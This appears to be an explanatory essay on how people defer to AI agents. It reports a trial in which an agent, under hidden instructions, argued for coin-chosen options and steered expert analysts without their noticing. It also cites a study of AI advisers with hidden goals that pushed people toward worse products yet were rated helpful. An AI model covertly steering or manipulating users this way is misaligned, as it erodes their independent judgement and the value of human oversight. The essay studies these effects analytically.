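Both options in each choice were defensible. For each participant and each choice, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and a fifth toss did the same for the final recommendation. The participants didn't know about the coin. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its option, to falsify nothing, and to switch if the data clearly went against that option.

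On the four analytical choices, they went with the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be 50%. The coin's share of the decisions can be worked out from this. Suppose nobody went against the agent out of spite, and let s be the share of choices that the agent's lean settled. People would have made the remaining choices the same way whatever the agent favoured, so half of those match the agent by luck:

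s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86

This gives s = 0.72, which matches Herdagdelen and colleagues' own estimate of the effect, 72 percentage points. A coin toss therefore settled nearly three quarters of the choices the experts were supposed to make.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other one, they switched in 60% of cases, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the trial. The agent stated its side before the participant did in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

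The effect on the final recommendation was less direct. The fifth coin toss shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069), but the earlier choices had already moved the estimate up or down. Knowing which way the agent leaned on each of those choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with 50 participants the difference is about ten people.

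Afterwards, 52% of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

### How far the trial reaches

Unlike most working agents, this one was told to argue for one side. But an agent without an assigned side wasn't neutral either. Cornelißen reports that it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, with no side assigned at random, analysts at many organisations would therefore hear the same case for the same options. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, but it would be weaker evidence than that because their judgements would be correlated.

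The other limits are more serious. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. No group worked with a human colleague who argued for the coin's choice, so the trial can't show that people defer more to an agent than to a confident co-worker. Cornelißen points out that whoever speaks first in a meeting has a similar influence.

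The participants also had little reason to resist the agent, since both options were sound, the client was fictional, and going along saved effort. An analyst who knew the field well and had to defend the result to a real board would probably follow the agent less than 86% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were persuaded or just went along.

### Deference when neither option is wrong

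Suppose that eight in ten of the cooperative's farms are small, and that the programme raises productivity by 5% on small farms and 1% on large ones. The large farms grow 60% of the crop. The two ways of weighting then give:

Every farm equal: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

By production: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%

Both figures are correct, but only the first meets the board's threshold. It describes the average member, while the second describes the cooperative's harvest. The right one to use depends on the cooperative's purpose, which the board hadn't stated.

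An analyst who follows the agent here makes no error. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on "overreliance" assumes a decision has a right answer. That research therefore can't be used to identify what went wrong here. The board hired an analyst to get an experienced person's view of which question to ask, and it doesn't get one. It can't tell this from the report, because the analyst signed it and explained every choice, and a reviewer looking for mistakes wouldn't find any.

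According to *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), for decision support to be legitimate, an adviser's justification must convince the person it is meant for and come from an active search for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. The agent in the trial easily met the first condition but failed the second, because it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

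People can also be wrong to defer to an AI. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated options such as fitness trackers before and after talking to an AI adviser. One of the four options was designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by five to eight times. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful.

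### When adding a person helps

A person who reviews a machine's yes-or-no decisions can do two things to its accuracy. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

change in accuracy = ce − w(1 − e)

A reviewer who corrects half of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 8% of its correct decisions adds 9.4 percentage points of accuracy if the machine is wrong 30% of the time, but subtracts 5.1 points if it is wrong 5% of the time. The break-even error rate is w/(c + w), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and w is the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns. In this example it is about 14%. A useful reviewer can therefore become harmful as the machine improves, even if the reviewer does nothing differently. A reviewer who approves everything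 has no effect on accuracy, but costs money and makes it look as though someone has checked the decisions.

Older experiments fit this pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short when it was the AI. It also fell short on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. The AI systems in those experiments are long out of date, but the formula suggests why stronger ones wouldn't reverse the result unless reviewers also get better at knowing when to step in, which most of the bail judges who overruled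 an algorithm couldn't do.

The newer evidence comes from agents that do most of the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that in the Anthropic trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). So the comparison is between roughly six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50, in groups that may have differed from the start. The agent probably prevented errors, but any estimate of the size of the effect is a guess.

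*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Twenty professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to give invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less. Everyone had the agent, so the study compares ways of using it and doesn't measure how people perform without it. Both this result and the earlier one would follow if agents write better code than most people but still make errors that only an attentive expert catches. But the 20 participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more.

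Several changes might make a reviewer more useful. The Anthropic trial's researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner would instruct the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Netflix, which has built an agent for causal analysis, combines human oversight with audits of the agent's process, according to InfoQ (2026). Such an audit can catch a coding error, but it would catch a one-sided choice of measure only if the auditor asked what the alternatives were.

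### A rule for delegating

A manager can combine these considerations in a short calculation. Let g be the average gain per decision from letting the machine decide instead of a person, counting both better everyday results and saved time. Let q be the added chance of an error that nobody can undo, and L the cost of such an error. A human check costs k per decision and catches a share c of those errors. Compared with leaving the decision to a person, the expected gains are:

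Machine alone: g − qL

Machine with a check: g − k − (1 − c)qL

The manager should pick the larger of the two, or keep the decision with a person if both are negative. Errors that the firm can fix belong in g, since they cost only the expense of fixing them.

Here are three decisions at an invented online shop. In each case a check catches 80% of the irreversible errors:

| Decision | g | q | L | k | Machine alone | With a check | Best choice |
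|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a small order | $6 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $4 | $5.80 | $1.96 | Machine alone |
| Prepay a new supplier | $60 | 1 in 500 | $50,000 | $20 | −$40 | $20 | Machine with a check |
| Delete old customer records | $30 | 1 in 500 | $50,000 | $20 | −$70 | −$10 | Person |

Checking refunds wastes money, because the check costs twenty times as much as the errors it could prevent. Delegating the supplier decision is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 60% of the bad payments. Otherwise, the shop should leave the decision to a person. A manager who assumes a catch rate of 80% because a competent employee signs every payment is relying on the assumption that failed in the Anthropic trial.

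The shop can measure c by slipping known errors into the queue. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 50 planted bad payments, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is high enough to justify the check. The shop can also use planted cases to measure how often the reviewer rejects good payments, which the formula leaves out. This doesn't work for judgement calls, because the shop has no known errors to plant. For those, it could have some reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation and compare their choices with those of reviewers who see it first.

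Estimating q takes longer. By the rule of three, the shop would need 1,500 payments without a disaster to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 500, and it would have to check them all in the meantime. It could lower L instead, for example by capping the first payment to any new supplier at $5,000. If the loss were $5,000 instead of $50,000, the shop would gain $50 per decision by letting the machine act alone, and the check would no longer be worth its cost. Making mistakes smaller or easier to reverse can therefore make delegation safer than adding an approver would. The shop could also make deletions of customer records reversible by archiving the records for a year first.

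The rule does not settle whether to make the handover that the executives argued about. A thousand good refund decisions would not help estimate q or L for that choice. A society would transfer its government once, so it would have no earlier transfers from which to estimate q, and L would include losing the power to reverse the decision.
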